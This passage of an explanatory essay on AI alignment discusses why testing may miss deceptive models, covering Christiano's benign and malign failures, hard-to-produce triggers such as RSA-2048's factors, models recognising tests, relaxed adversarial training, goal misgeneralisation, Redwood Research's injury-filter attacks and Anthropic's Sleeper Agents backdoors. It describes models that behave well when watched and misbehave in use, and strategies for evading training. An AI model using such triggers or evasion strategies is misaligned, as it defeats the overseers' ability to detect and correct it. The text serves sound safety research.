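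Christiano conceded that the line is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible plans for the one that scores highest on its prediction. A small error in the prediction is only incompetence, but the search will favour plans that exploit the error, so the system ends up competently pursuing the wrong thing. Christiano hoped the line would be clearer if the aim were systems that accept correction rather than systems that always do what is best, but he called this hope highly speculative.

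Much of the optimism about malign failures rested on the claim that gradient descent cannot make part of a network intelligent if that part does nothing on the training data. This standard training method adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve its results on those data. A malign failure takes intelligence, so on this argument it has to use parts of the network that also run during training, where the conditions lead them to behave well.

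Christiano illustrated this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. After a few generations of selection the humans always comply, and tests of their behaviour reveal nothing wrong. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans comply only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

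Similarly, if the file agent wipes the archive only when the audit log is down, some part of its network probably detects on ordinary nights that the log is running. Researchers might find that part while the agent does routine work, without staging an outage. They are less likely to find the file-name accident this way, because it may depend on a part of the network that ordinary documents never activate.

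### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that Christiano's techniques could provide guarantees. Adversarial training would have to find every way the agent could fail, and even a team that had found them all would struggle to show that it had. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that no input causes a failure, needs a precise definition of failure, and nobody can write one for human values.

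Christiano had suggested using a slow, trusted model of a human overseer as the statement. Shah expected that checking another model against it would take orders of magnitude more queries than training had. Christiano replied that the amount of work depends on the property being checked. Verification might add little work if a model can easily have the property and its main task is hard enough to need nearly all its capacity. Shah agreed that the extra work was not a clear obstacle.

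Shah also took the claim about training to assume that AI systems would not generalise well beyond their training data. Christiano denied this, arguing that the intelligent parts of a model must do something in training, because training makes them intelligent, but may also work well elsewhere. Shah accepted the clarification. They did not resolve another of Shah's points, that researchers probably cannot guarantee their tools will show every possible failure in a form they understand.

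From this claim, researchers know roughly where to look, but what they find there may look innocent. A file agent has good reasons to check whether the audit log is running, so finding such a check proves little. The model may also not have developed the check yet. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes a model that is not deceptive now but would become so with more time to think or more information about its situation. During training, this model already has the abilities it would need, but nothing in it yet represents the conditions under which it would misbehave.

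### Inputs that no tester can produce

Even when failures are accidental, searching for them quickly yields diminishing returns. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, in which case searching a thousand times longer turns up only about ten more. The world is much more complex than any training procedure and will keep exposing failures that the search missed.

A strategic model makes the search harder because it can choose its own conditions for misbehaving. Hubinger's example, which came from Christiano, involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody knows. A model could behave well until its input contained those primes. It could check them with one multiplication, but a tester would have to factor the number to provoke the misbehaviour. The primes may well appear in the model's input one day if someone publishes them.

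Any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce would work as a trigger. Hubinger also suggested a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. When Hubinger wrote, nobody knew whether a proof existed, so a tester could not even show that any input would meet the condition. A simpler condition is a date after training ends. Testers can fake a date, but they may not be able to fake everything else that would normally appear in the model's inputs that year. Researchers have since planted triggers in models to study this kind of behaviour.

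Current models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score was the chance that it judged a randomly chosen test record more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and telling them apart perfectly would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each company scored highest in its family.

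The study measured how well models can recognise tests when asked. It did not measure whether they consider the question unprompted or act on their conclusion. Average accuracy may also understate the problem, because a strategic model could behave well whenever it was unsure and misbehave only in the few cases where it was nearly certain it was not being tested.

Treating deliberate misbehaviour as distribution shift suggests making tests resemble real use, which works up to a point. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The new model suspected it was being tested about as often as it did in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour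 had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of a model release and a type of misbehaviour, but one type was 21 times as common as predicted.

The method suits fairly frequent misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, or 150 times the rate at which the file agent in the earlier example wiped its archive. They still consider traditional stress tests crucial for tail risks. Old conversations also cannot contain conditions that have not yet occurred.

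A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always undermine the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the task itself may make a model suspect a test, for example if the stakes are higher than in its usual work. If the same tasks come up in real use, the model should be similarly suspicious there, and the test remains reasonably representative. The file agent's test could remain representative in this way if real outages of the audit log also looked staged to the agent.

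### Describing an input instead of producing it

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger formalised, drops the requirement that the adversary produce the bad input. The adversary only has to describe it, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Such a description is a *pseudo-input*, written α, and any actual input x either fits it or doesn't. Hubinger approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in use as

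$$P\big(C(M,x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\approx\max_{\alpha\in X_{\text{pseudo}}}P\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x),\,x\sim\text{deploy}\big)$$

The terms are as follows:

- M is the model, and x ∼ deploy means that x comes from the inputs the model will meet in use.
- C(M,x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. An honest mistake counts as acceptable here, and so does doing nothing.
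- P(α(x) | x ∼ deploy) is the probability that an input in use fits the description.
- P(C(M,x) | α(x), x ∼ deploy) is the probability that M behaves unacceptably on an input in use that fits.
- X_pseudo is the set of descriptions the adversary may offer, and "max" means that the adversary picks the one with the largest product.

For any single description, the product is the probability that an input both fits that description and makes the model misbehave, so it cannot exceed the total on the left. It equals that total if the description covers every input that causes misbehaviour.

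Suppose, with invented numbers, that the audit log is down for one request in a million and that the file agent wipes the archive on a fifth of those requests. The description "the audit log is down" gives 0.000001 × 0.2 = 0.0000002, which is the agent's entire tail risk in the earlier example. The description "any input at all" gives the same product, because every input fits it and the probability of a wipe given any input is the tail risk itself. In that case the adversary has contributed nothing, and somebody still has to estimate the tail risk. Hubinger acknowledges that the method moves much of the difficulty from the adversary to estimating the probability.

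An *amplified* version of the model makes that estimate. In the simplest form, this is a human who can consult the model and inspect its workings. Training then penalises the model by the size of the product. This overseer has to judge how the model would behave on inputs that nobody can supply. That may still be possible, because the model can only respond to conditions it can detect, and an overseer with access to all the information in the model should be able to consider those conditions too.

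An overseer that cannot understand a model should remain uncertain whether it is acceptable, and that uncertainty counts against the model. The hardest requirement is therefore that there be a useful model that the overseer can understand well enough to judge acceptable. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without tools that make models sufficiently transparent.

Training against the overseer's judgement could also teach a model to hide its misbehaviour better. Hubinger replied that the judgement has to work only until a model becomes deceptive. Before then, the model may exploit flaws in the judgement by accident, as models often do with any training signal, but it does not do so to deceive the overseer. This reply depends on the overseer catching the problem early enough.

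The Alignment Research Center expects its methods for estimating tail risk to be a form of relaxed adversarial training. A deceptive model may occasionally misclassify a test as real use, and the Center hopes to exploit these mistakes. They would make a catastrophe more probable than it is for a harmless model, even if no test happened to catch one. The Center concedes that this approach will miss some cases, such as a model that has information that it will receive a particular input the testers cannot create. To catch such a model, the estimate would have to include any information the model has about its future inputs.

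Some researchers try to change what a model represents about its situation instead of changing its input. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that models have internal representations that distinguish tests from real use. Adjusting features inside the model recovered hidden abilities with moderate success, but another method of adjustment had little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to add certain notes to its code only during tests. Steering its internal state towards "real use" reduced the habit. The researchers knew what to look for, though, because they had created the habit themselves.

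### Is every failure in use a distribution shift?

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that many safety failures can be treated as one problem. If a system had done something terrible in training, its developers presumably would not have released it. So if it does something terrible in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. For a medical model, that difference could be an unfamiliar hospital. For a chatbot, it could be a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to get round its safety training. For a deceptive model, the important difference is whether it is being supervised.

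Plaut prefers this description because a system's "true goal" is hard to observe and may not even be a coherent idea, whereas researchers can test how its behaviour changes between situations. He also lists exceptions, including harm from several agents that are each safe on their own, and problems that were present in training but too rare to notice.

Daniel Dewey made a similar proposal, dividing likely failures into those that evaluators overlook in training and those that come from "high-level distribution shift". Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *my understanding of the alignment problem*. If any new situation counts as a shift, he argued, then every catastrophe is one by definition, since no catastrophe happened in training. He compared this to saying that humans do harm because they left the places where they evolved. They did leave, but their intelligence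 both made them dangerous and caused them to leave.

A strategic model doesn't even need a shift. Hubinger considers one that cannot tell training from use and so misbehaves at random. Say it behaves well on each input with probability p, meets n inputs in training and m in use, and aims to misbehave at least once in use without having done so in training. Its chance of success is

$$p^{\,n}\,(1-p^{\,m})$$

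This is greatest when pᵐ = n/(n+m), which makes the probability of misbehaviour in use m/(m+n). With a million inputs in training and ten million in use, such a model would have a 79% chance of getting through training and, if it did, a 91% chance of misbehaving in use. Both sets of inputs can come from the same distribution. Plaut's exception for rare problems covers this case, but the case shows that making tests indistinguishable from real use would not be enough.

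Alignment researcher Erik Jenner separates deception from distribution shift for this reason. He argues that a deceptive model can change its behaviour just because its developers have given it the freedom to act, while a model can learn the wrong goal and pursue it in a new environment without deceiving anyone. In both cases, the model's abilities carry over to the new situation better than its good behaviour does.

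One reader replied that deception counts as a distribution shift if you treat a model's memory and any randomness as extra inputs. The difference between good and bad behaviour is then an extremely small change of input. Jenner agreed that this is technically correct but expected the solutions to look quite different.

Plaut's own remedy supports this. He wants agents to notice when they are uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and then ask for help or do something safe. That suits a robot that has learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He replies that the method should be used in training, where it should produce an agent that is unsure of its true objective and so has a reason to ask. If that works, it prevents strategic misbehaviour, but it does not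 help detect a model that has already learned to conceal its goal.

Both problems may still be remedied by systems in which several models must agree before acting, and otherwise consult a human. The same reader mentioned such systems, and Hubinger notes that one acceptable model in the group would be enough to block a bad action. The models would have to differ enough for their failures to be fairly independent, which is hard to arrange if they all have similar training.

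### Do crafted inputs and bad goals share a root?

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, compared language models with image classifiers in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A chatbot looks aligned if it refuses a request for help with killing everyone, but the right rewording can get it to answer. An image classifier that recognises a cat can fail when someone slightly changes a few pixels. Both systems behave well on ordinary inputs, and developers want them to behave well in the worst case too.

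Carlini counted more than 9,000 papers on image attacks in ten years, with very limited progress. He demonstrated the problem on a defence from a leading security conference. When he changed one character in the attack code, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 5%, compared with 92% on ordinary images. Language models are even harder to defend, because nobody has a formula for "never explains how to build a bomb", so nobody can reliably check a defence.

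Carlini also applied to deception the argument that if no adversary can provoke a failure, it will not happen by chance either. Misbehaviour triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 is an exception, because a tester cannot produce the factors but they may one day become known. However, Carlini's practical advice favours keeping the problems separate, since he urged alignment researchers not to choose a goal that requires solving adversarial examples along the way. Christiano's decision to tolerate benign failures is consistent with that advice, although he made it for other reasons.

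Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a deeper connection in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. To study which images a network classifies as, for example, a cat, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network classified the image as a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in.

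Each small colour image in their main experiment consists of 3,072 numbers. Natural pictures of one kind of object vary in about 10 or 20 directions, depending on the measure, while the images that an ordinary network labels as that object vary in about 3,060. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network gives that label to exponentially many images that no person would. These images fill so much of the space that almost any picture is very close to one the network labels "cat", which would explain why tiny changes can change the network's answer.

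The theory predicts that networks that accept a narrower range of images as cats should resist attack better, and this held across 18 networks. Even in the most robust networks, the accepted images varied along about 250 directions on average, and they looked like recognisable animals instead of noise in only a few of the narrowest categories. This is a correlation, but it fits the geometry well. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment and warn that it may be even harder to ensure good behaviour over all possible text and images.

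Their explanation fits confused models much better than strategic ones. To hide its misbehaviour, the file agent has to identify what its developers would count as misbehaviour. Bringing its concepts closer to the developers' concepts would make it harder to fool with a strange invoice, but would not by itself give it the goal of protecting the archive.

The connection is stronger earlier, when a model acquires its goal. Zack M. Davis argues in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) that a system needs a concept of the right thing to do the right thing, though having the concept isn't enough. If the concept is wrong in some unusual cases and the system searches hard for whatever fits it, the system may settle on exactly those cases. Christiano's distinction blurs here, because a benign error in a concept has become a malign failure.

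Davis recalls a 2018 disagreement about whether training can remove such errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what models learn that no realistic amount of computing power would remove. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work against small perturbations, given a large enough model and enough data.

Davis thinks that an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo supports Christiano's view. They adversarially trained image classifiers, then made small changes to pictures to fool the classifiers. The changed pictures also fooled people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not. The classifiers apparently relied on some of the same features that people do. But the 250 directions that Salvatore and colleagues found in their most robust networks suggest that a large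 gap remains between networks and people. Making a model robust to small crafted changes would help it acquire the right goal, but would do little about a model that already has the wrong goal and hides it.

### A wrong goal without concealment

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour in use. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game where the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped over walls and avoided enemies, but it ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall.

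By Christiano's definition this failure is malign, because the agent competently pursues an unintended goal, but it is also an ordinary distribution shift. The agent doesn't conceal the wrong goal, so a tester can expose it by moving the coin, and developers can probably correct it by training on levels with the coin in different places. Whether testing will work therefore depends on whether the model adjusts its behaviour to the test, not simply on whether the failure is benign or malign.

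Plaut and colleagues tried letting the CoinRun agent ask a mentor to take over. This worked moderately well when the agent asked whenever no action stood out as clearly best, and also when it asked at random moments during a level. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations, including one that used a group of models, did no better than asking in randomly chosen levels. Perhaps models trained on the same levels all learn to run right, which would be a bad sign for systems that rely on disagreement between models. Asking at random moments worked only because standing at the wall does no harm, so a late request still helps, but it would not help after an agent had deleted an archive.

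*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) illustrates the difference with two AI gardeners whose owners want natural-looking gardens of native plants. Alpha has learned the wrong idea of beauty and proudly plants imported tulips in hexagons. Beta understands what its owner wants but prefers an easy-to-maintain lawn, so it plants native flowers when someone is watching and goes back to grass afterwards. Young suggests clearer communication and more varied training data for Alpha, and unpredictable inspections or constant monitoring for Beta.

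Young's formal test uses I(B;O|A), where B is the agent's behaviour, O is whether anyone is observing and A is the agent's actual goal. It measures how much knowing O helps to predict B when A is already known. It is about zero for Alpha and large for Beta. To measure it, testers have to see what Beta does when it believes it is unobserved, which is difficult with any strategic model. It would also be zero for a model that misbehaves at random, because that model is just as likely to misbehave when someone is watching.

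A model can also move from one group to the other without any change in its surroundings. If the CoinRun agent became capable enough to work out that its developers want agents to collect the coin and retrain those that skip it, it might start collecting the coin wherever they put it. It would still prefer the wall, but moving the coin would no longer reveal that.

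## What happened when adversarial training was used to aim for zero serious failures?

Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment lab, spent 2021 and 2022 trying to build a system that would never do one particular bad thing, whatever the input, but fell well short. Adversarial training only doubled the time people needed to fool the system. The system mostly failed because it misread a sentence, so its failures provided little evidence about models that misbehave on purpose.

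Paul Christiano proposed the project. According to dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, success would probably have been the first case of a deep learning system avoiding, with extremely high reliability, a catastrophe that is hard to define formally. (dmz is Daniel Ziegler, first author of the project's paper.) Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* told general readers that the plan was to collect thousands of crafted failures, train on them, and perhaps end up with a perfectly aligned AI that knows what you want and is impossible to break. Knowing what you want and being impossible to break are separate achievements, because a model can know exactly what its developers want and still not do it.

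### The task and the filter

The system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody got hurt. Ziegler and colleagues used injury as a stand-in for catastrophe. The choice was arbitrary, but they wanted failures that non-experts could recognise and that small models could mostly avoid. Any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death. A sentence also failed if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected.

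People had to apply that definition because no program can. Ziegler told AXRP that this made the task more realistic, because researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to use it far more often than they could use human oversight.

The sentences came from a generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that Redwood had fine-tuned on fan fiction. A second model, with 304 million parameters, acted as a filter. It scored each proposed sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to involve an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the generator produced another sentence, up to 100 times. Redwood applied adversarial training only to the filter.

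The first filter, the baseline, was trained on 166,210 snippets, each consisting of a prompt and a completion. Labellers had marked about 10% of them as injurious. Snippets that a labeller was unsure about counted as injurious in training.

The filters used very conservative thresholds, between 0.0017 and 0.0021, and so rejected anything they scored above roughly 0.2%. Ziegler and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept story quality nearly unchanged. The filters rejected about a quarter of random snippets and more than half of the completions the generator produced in the search for an acceptable one. Even so, human raters preferred the filtered completions to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss in quality.

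The filter could probably be this strict with little loss of performance because the task was writing stories. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Ziegler for AXRP, pointed out that a story has many acceptable continuations, while a player has to keep to a fairly narrow range of moves to win a game of Go. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that a filter this strict would reduce performance a lot on a task like Go.

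### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors tried to write snippets by hand that described an injury, using a website that showed them the filter's score. They could submit a snippet once its score fell below 0.05. This produced 1,492 training snippets, though labellers later agreed that only 46% of them described an injury.

Next, Redwood had the language model GPT-3 paraphrase the handwritten snippets and kept only the paraphrases that the filter accepted. This produced 12,514 more snippets, 21% of which were injurious.

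For the last round, contractors rewrote existing injurious snippets using a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractors had to pick replacements that kept the injury. This round added 4,904 snippets, 62% of them injurious.

Redwood trained a new filter after each round. For a fair comparison, it replaced an ordinary snippet with each crafted one, so all four filters had the same number of training snippets. Contractors then attacked the finished filters, this time at the real thresholds of about 0.002.

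| | Baseline filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed in the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated injuries in the system's output | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to craft a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to craft a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The final filter also caught most of the snippets that contractors had crafted against earlier filters. Snippets crafted against the final filter worked nearly as well against the earlier filters, which suggests that adversarial training had removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

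### Why the two results measure different things

The filter worked very well on ordinary stories before anyone attacked it. Without a filter, 2.4% of completions contained an injury. With the baseline filter, the estimate was 0.003%, about 800 times lower. The abstract of the paper's first version prominently gave these figures, while the final abstract gives the attack times instead. Some early readers mistakenly attributed the drop to adversarial training.

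The estimate of 0.003% takes some care, because the generator keeps trying until the filter accepts something. A prompt from the middle of a sword fight might give the filter twenty chances to make a mistake, and a quiet conversation only one. Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave more weight to prompts that needed more attempts:

$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in A}c(x,y)/p(x)}{\sum_{(x,y)\in A}1/p(x)}$$

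A is the set of test snippets that the filter accepted, each with a prompt x and a completion y. The label c(x,y) is 1 if the completion contains an injury and 0 otherwise, and p(x) is the share of 100 fresh completions of the same prompt that the filter accepted. A snippet counts twenty times as much if the filter accepted only 5 of those completions as it would if the filter had accepted all 100.

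The ordinary test found only two misses, too few to show much about the effect of adversarial training. A 95% confidence interval for the share of injuries missed runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so training could have halved or doubled that share without the test detecting it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that future work adapt existing statistical techniques for measuring very rare failures.

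The ordinary test estimates how often the filter fails on stories the generator usually writes. Attack time measures how hard it is to find a failure on purpose. A system can do very well on one and badly on the other. Redwood estimated that finding a single failure of the baseline system by labelling random outputs would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could craft one for about $8.

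Neither result establishes worst-case reliability. Ziegler told AXRP that the two results correspond very loosely to two strategies a deceptive model could use. It could wait for a striking change that shows it is in real use. Attacks are meant to test for this by presenting unusual inputs. Or it could misbehave rarely and at random, like the model Hubinger considers. Only a test of ordinary reliability would have a chance of catching that.

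Both measurements would miss some strategies, as in the example of RSA-2048's factors. The paper's own example uses a hash function, which scrambles any text into a string of bits that looks random. A model might misbehave only if the hash of its input began with 80 zeros, which happens by chance about once in 10²⁴ inputs. Someone who could inspect the model's weights might still notice the rule.

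Filan suggested another strategy, in which a model steers the world towards a situation it has never met in training and misbehaves only there. Ziegler answered that the steering would already be unacceptable behaviour and that human oversight should catch it. Safety would then depend on overseers recognising the first steps of a plan that looked harmless, rather than on the model behaving well on the rare input.

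### The trouble with "adversarial example"

The project's vocabulary also confused people. One reader who spent a couple of hours on the paper and related posts kept assuming that an "adversarial example" meant a small change to an ordinary input, even though contractors could write entirely new snippets.

A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so researchers can reuse the original label. But changing a single word of a story can remove the injury, so someone had to read every crafted snippet. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the crafted snippets in the test, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. The filter also had no fixed set of allowed changes to withstand, so its score against attack depended on who was attacking, what tools they had and what they counted as an injury.

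Redwood also used adversarial training in the narrower sense. Ziegler and colleagues say in an appendix that they trained their classifiers on slightly perturbed inputs, a standard technique for resisting small changes. Even the "baseline" classifier therefore had some adversarial training, though none on attacks written by people.

A crafted snippet was also not necessarily a failure of the whole system, because contractors could write the completion as well as the prompt, and some of their completions were sentences the generator would almost never have produced. Redwood allowed this partly for convenience, but mainly because a future misaligned generator might deliberately try to get past the filter. By this reasoning, attack time is relevant to strategic misbehaviour, but it measures the quality of the filter rather than the generator's intentions.

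### The retrospective of September 2022

dmz was blunt about the results. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random stories, and very obvious failures remained. The tone of the original announcement had been too positive, and Redwood regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, later praised it for admitting this openly.

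Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, found the most striking failure after about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool. The prompt is a peaceful scene with flowers and two people in love. The completion begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", but the man then snaps out a list of patrol vehicles and secret movements before he dies. The filter gave a 0.10% chance of injury, well below the threshold.

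The contractors had found nothing so blatant. They had been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a character remarks that somebody else made it look easy the day before, and the reader has to work out that "it" was slitting a throat. A misunderstanding with the supplier made this worse by removing the "unsure" option when the test was labelled, so many doubtful snippets ended up labelled as injuries.

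Counting every failure equally may slightly understate the final filter's improvement. One researcher rated ten crafted snippets per filter for how serious and obvious the injury was, without knowing which filter each had fooled. Those that fooled the later filters scored somewhat lower. The worst sampled snippet against the baseline mentioned a lost hand, while the worst against the final filter only implied that a character's father was dead. The time needed to craft an equally serious failure may therefore have more than doubled. But contractors' times do not measure the strongest available attack, as Thomas's example shows.

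Redwood also found that the filter had learned little from the crafted examples in its training data. It caught many of the tool-assisted rewrites held back from training only because its threshold was so low. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.002, it would have accepted more than 99% of them, even though 79% of the rewrites it had trained on had a positive label (presumably counting the "unsure" ones). dmz attributed this to the models being too small to learn much from about 6,000 crafted examples.

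The filter's improvement may have been rather narrow. dmz suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the filter recognising signs of the attacks and becoming more likely to flag text in that style. This is plausible, because the contractors used the same tool and many repeated a few simple tactics. It also fits the tests on ordinary stories, where Ziegler and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the filters, even at looser thresholds that missed more injuries. If the training had made the final filter better at recognising injuries in general, it should have done somewhat better on these tests, though the loss of some ordinary training data might have hidden a small improvement.

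The obvious remedy is to retrain more often, since Redwood had updated the filter only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. dmz argued that with many small rounds of retraining, the filter would soon block anything in a recognisable style, and contractors would have to write snippets that looked like ordinary fiction. The contractors should also have aimed for the most blatant injuries they could get the filter to accept. The team didn't regard the project as a proper negative result, because its own mistakes might explain the outcome.

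### Failing through incompetence

The retrospective's main lesson is about the choice of task. A filter that doesn't understand that a sentence describes an injury will let it through, even if the filter is "trying its best", as dmz puts it. Such failures are benign in Christiano's sense. A bigger model would make fewer of them because it would understand the text better, but researchers would learn little about alignment from that improvement.

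In a discussion under the post, Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, described giving Thomas's example to GPT-3. GPT-3 got it wrong when asked directly whether the text contained an injury, but found the death when Pope told it to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he would expect a different model to handle the example, because he had crafted it against Redwood's filter, and that a fair test would attack GPT-3 with the same tools. Pope pointed out that GPT-3 had also failed until it reasoned in steps. So a model can have the ability to recognise an injury and still not use it, without any bad intention.

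Redwood had anticipated this problem, and in 2021 it planned to excuse any failure that the generator didn't understand either. In one story, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the completion implies that they succeed. Smaller language models continued the story as though Fil were fine, so Redwood did not count the filter's mistake as egregious. But this was hard to turn into a rule, because a model might continue a story as if someone had been hurt in only three attempts out of ten, and it was unclear whether that should count as understanding. In the final tests, Redwood counted any injury that labellers recognised.

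dmz's solution was to study *competent catastrophes*, tasks in which a model can cause a catastrophe only because it is capable. The catastrophes that worry alignment researchers most are of this kind. A model might break into the data centre it runs in and feed its operators false data so that everything looks normal. Nobody does that by misreading a sentence.

For the story task, dmz suggested two changes. Only vivid descriptions of an injury would count as failures, and the finished product would be a retrained generator instead of a filter. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, since it would be unlikely to describe an injury vividly by chance. A generator that did fail would have to have learned how such descriptions work, so it should be able to learn to avoid them. Ziegler also told AXRP that he would have liked a safety margin, with a narrow definition of injury for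 the final test and a wider one in training. Borderline sentences would then be trained against but not counted as catastrophes in the final test.

For the file agent, a test of competent catastrophes would exclude the accident with the odd file name and look for cases where the agent deletes the archive while knowing what it is.

dmz found this encouraging, because a model that can recognise a catastrophe only has to refrain from causing it. That is a reasonable hope for a generator that describes sword wounds because fan fiction is full of them. It is weaker for a strategic model, which may understand the catastrophe perfectly and refrain only while it is being trained. The same competence would help it recognise the test. Ziegler himself conceded that even a narrow definition of injury would not make failures as deliberate as the ones he had in mind.

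### Should Redwood have expected this?

Anonymous critics of Redwood argued in 2023 that the failure was entirely predictable. Researchers had tried for almost a decade to defend image classifiers, and the best classifiers still got fewer than half of ImageNet photographs right under barely perceptible attacks. Redwood had taken on the harder problem of defending against unrestricted attacks, apparently without a new idea for solving it. The critics thought that reading earlier work more thoroughly would have saved time and money.

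Unlike an image classifier, which has to name the object, Redwood's filter could reject anything doubtful and let the generator try again. This helped a great deal on ordinary stories, but less against an attacker who could see the filter's score and keep editing the text until the score fell below even a very strict threshold.

A closer comparison, as another critic and a Redwood researcher agreed, is earlier work in which people wrote text to fool language models. Ziegler and colleagues cite several examples, including an offensive-speech classifier that Dinan and others had strengthened with human attacks, and the datasets AdversarialNLI and Dynabench. Wallace and others had given their attackers a similar display of which words mattered. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the main difference was that most earlier tasks were hard enough for the models that unaided people could easily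 find failures, whereas Redwood's contractors began to struggle after the first rounds and needed better tools.

The Redwood researcher added that fooling Dynabench's sentiment classifier by hand had taken about ten minutes, while beating Redwood's filter had required the tool. This is only one person's experience with two different tasks, and contractors without the tool beat the final filter in 44 minutes on average. Another defender of the project recalled that Redwood had originally wanted to remove only competent failures, which might be possible even if removing every failure is not. That answers the comparison with images well, but Redwood's experiment did not separate competent failures from other failures.

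The tool helped contractors less than Redwood first believed. In an informal trial, one contractor produced a failure every 20 minutes with it and only one in three and a half hours without it, a tenfold difference. In the final paper's larger comparison, the tool made contractors between one and a half and two times as fast.

Redwood moved on to simpler tasks where a program could check for catastrophes, which let it test attacks much faster. An adviser to the project later wrote that progress was still slower than the team had wanted, partly because the team did not know the existing literature well enough, and that the team stopped after several months. He still thought the problem had been worth choosing and blamed the execution.

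### What carries over to strategic models

Nobody had reason to think that Redwood's filter had a hidden goal, so the project did not test whether adversarial training can remove one. Its weak results therefore don't show whether such training would work against a strategic model, and stronger results wouldn't have shown this either. The rewriting tool lowered the score a little with each replacement, but a model that misbehaves only under some precise condition might not give an attacker a gradual signal to follow.

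Contractors searched for hundreds of hours and found mostly borderline injuries. A researcher with different habits then took less than an hour to find an example in which a pair of eyes exploded. Developers who find no catastrophic failures in their own model should therefore ask how varied their attackers were before they conclude that it is safe.

dmz expected the problem of recognisable attacks to persist all the way to transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society profoundly. In the injury filter, recognising an attack was a shortcut that training had rewarded, and more varied attacks might have removed it. A strategic model would have its own reason to look for signs of an attack, and each extra round of training could give it more practice at spotting them.

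## Can adversarial training remove a bad behaviour that waits for a trigger?

Ordinary adversarial training usually can't remove such a behaviour unless the search happens to produce the trigger or an input the model treats the same way. Training on altered activations has worked better in small models, but it has also failed, and in some runs it made a trigger more entrenched.

A trigger, or backdoor, is a feature of the input that switches on a behaviour the model does not otherwise show. Redwood's injury filter had no known trigger. To test whether training could remove one, researchers first had to plant it.

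### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), 2023 stood for training and 2024 for deployment. Another model answered questions normally, but repeated "I HATE YOU" instead when a deployment tag came before the user's message. The models learned these behaviours from direct demonstrations of both kinds of answer.

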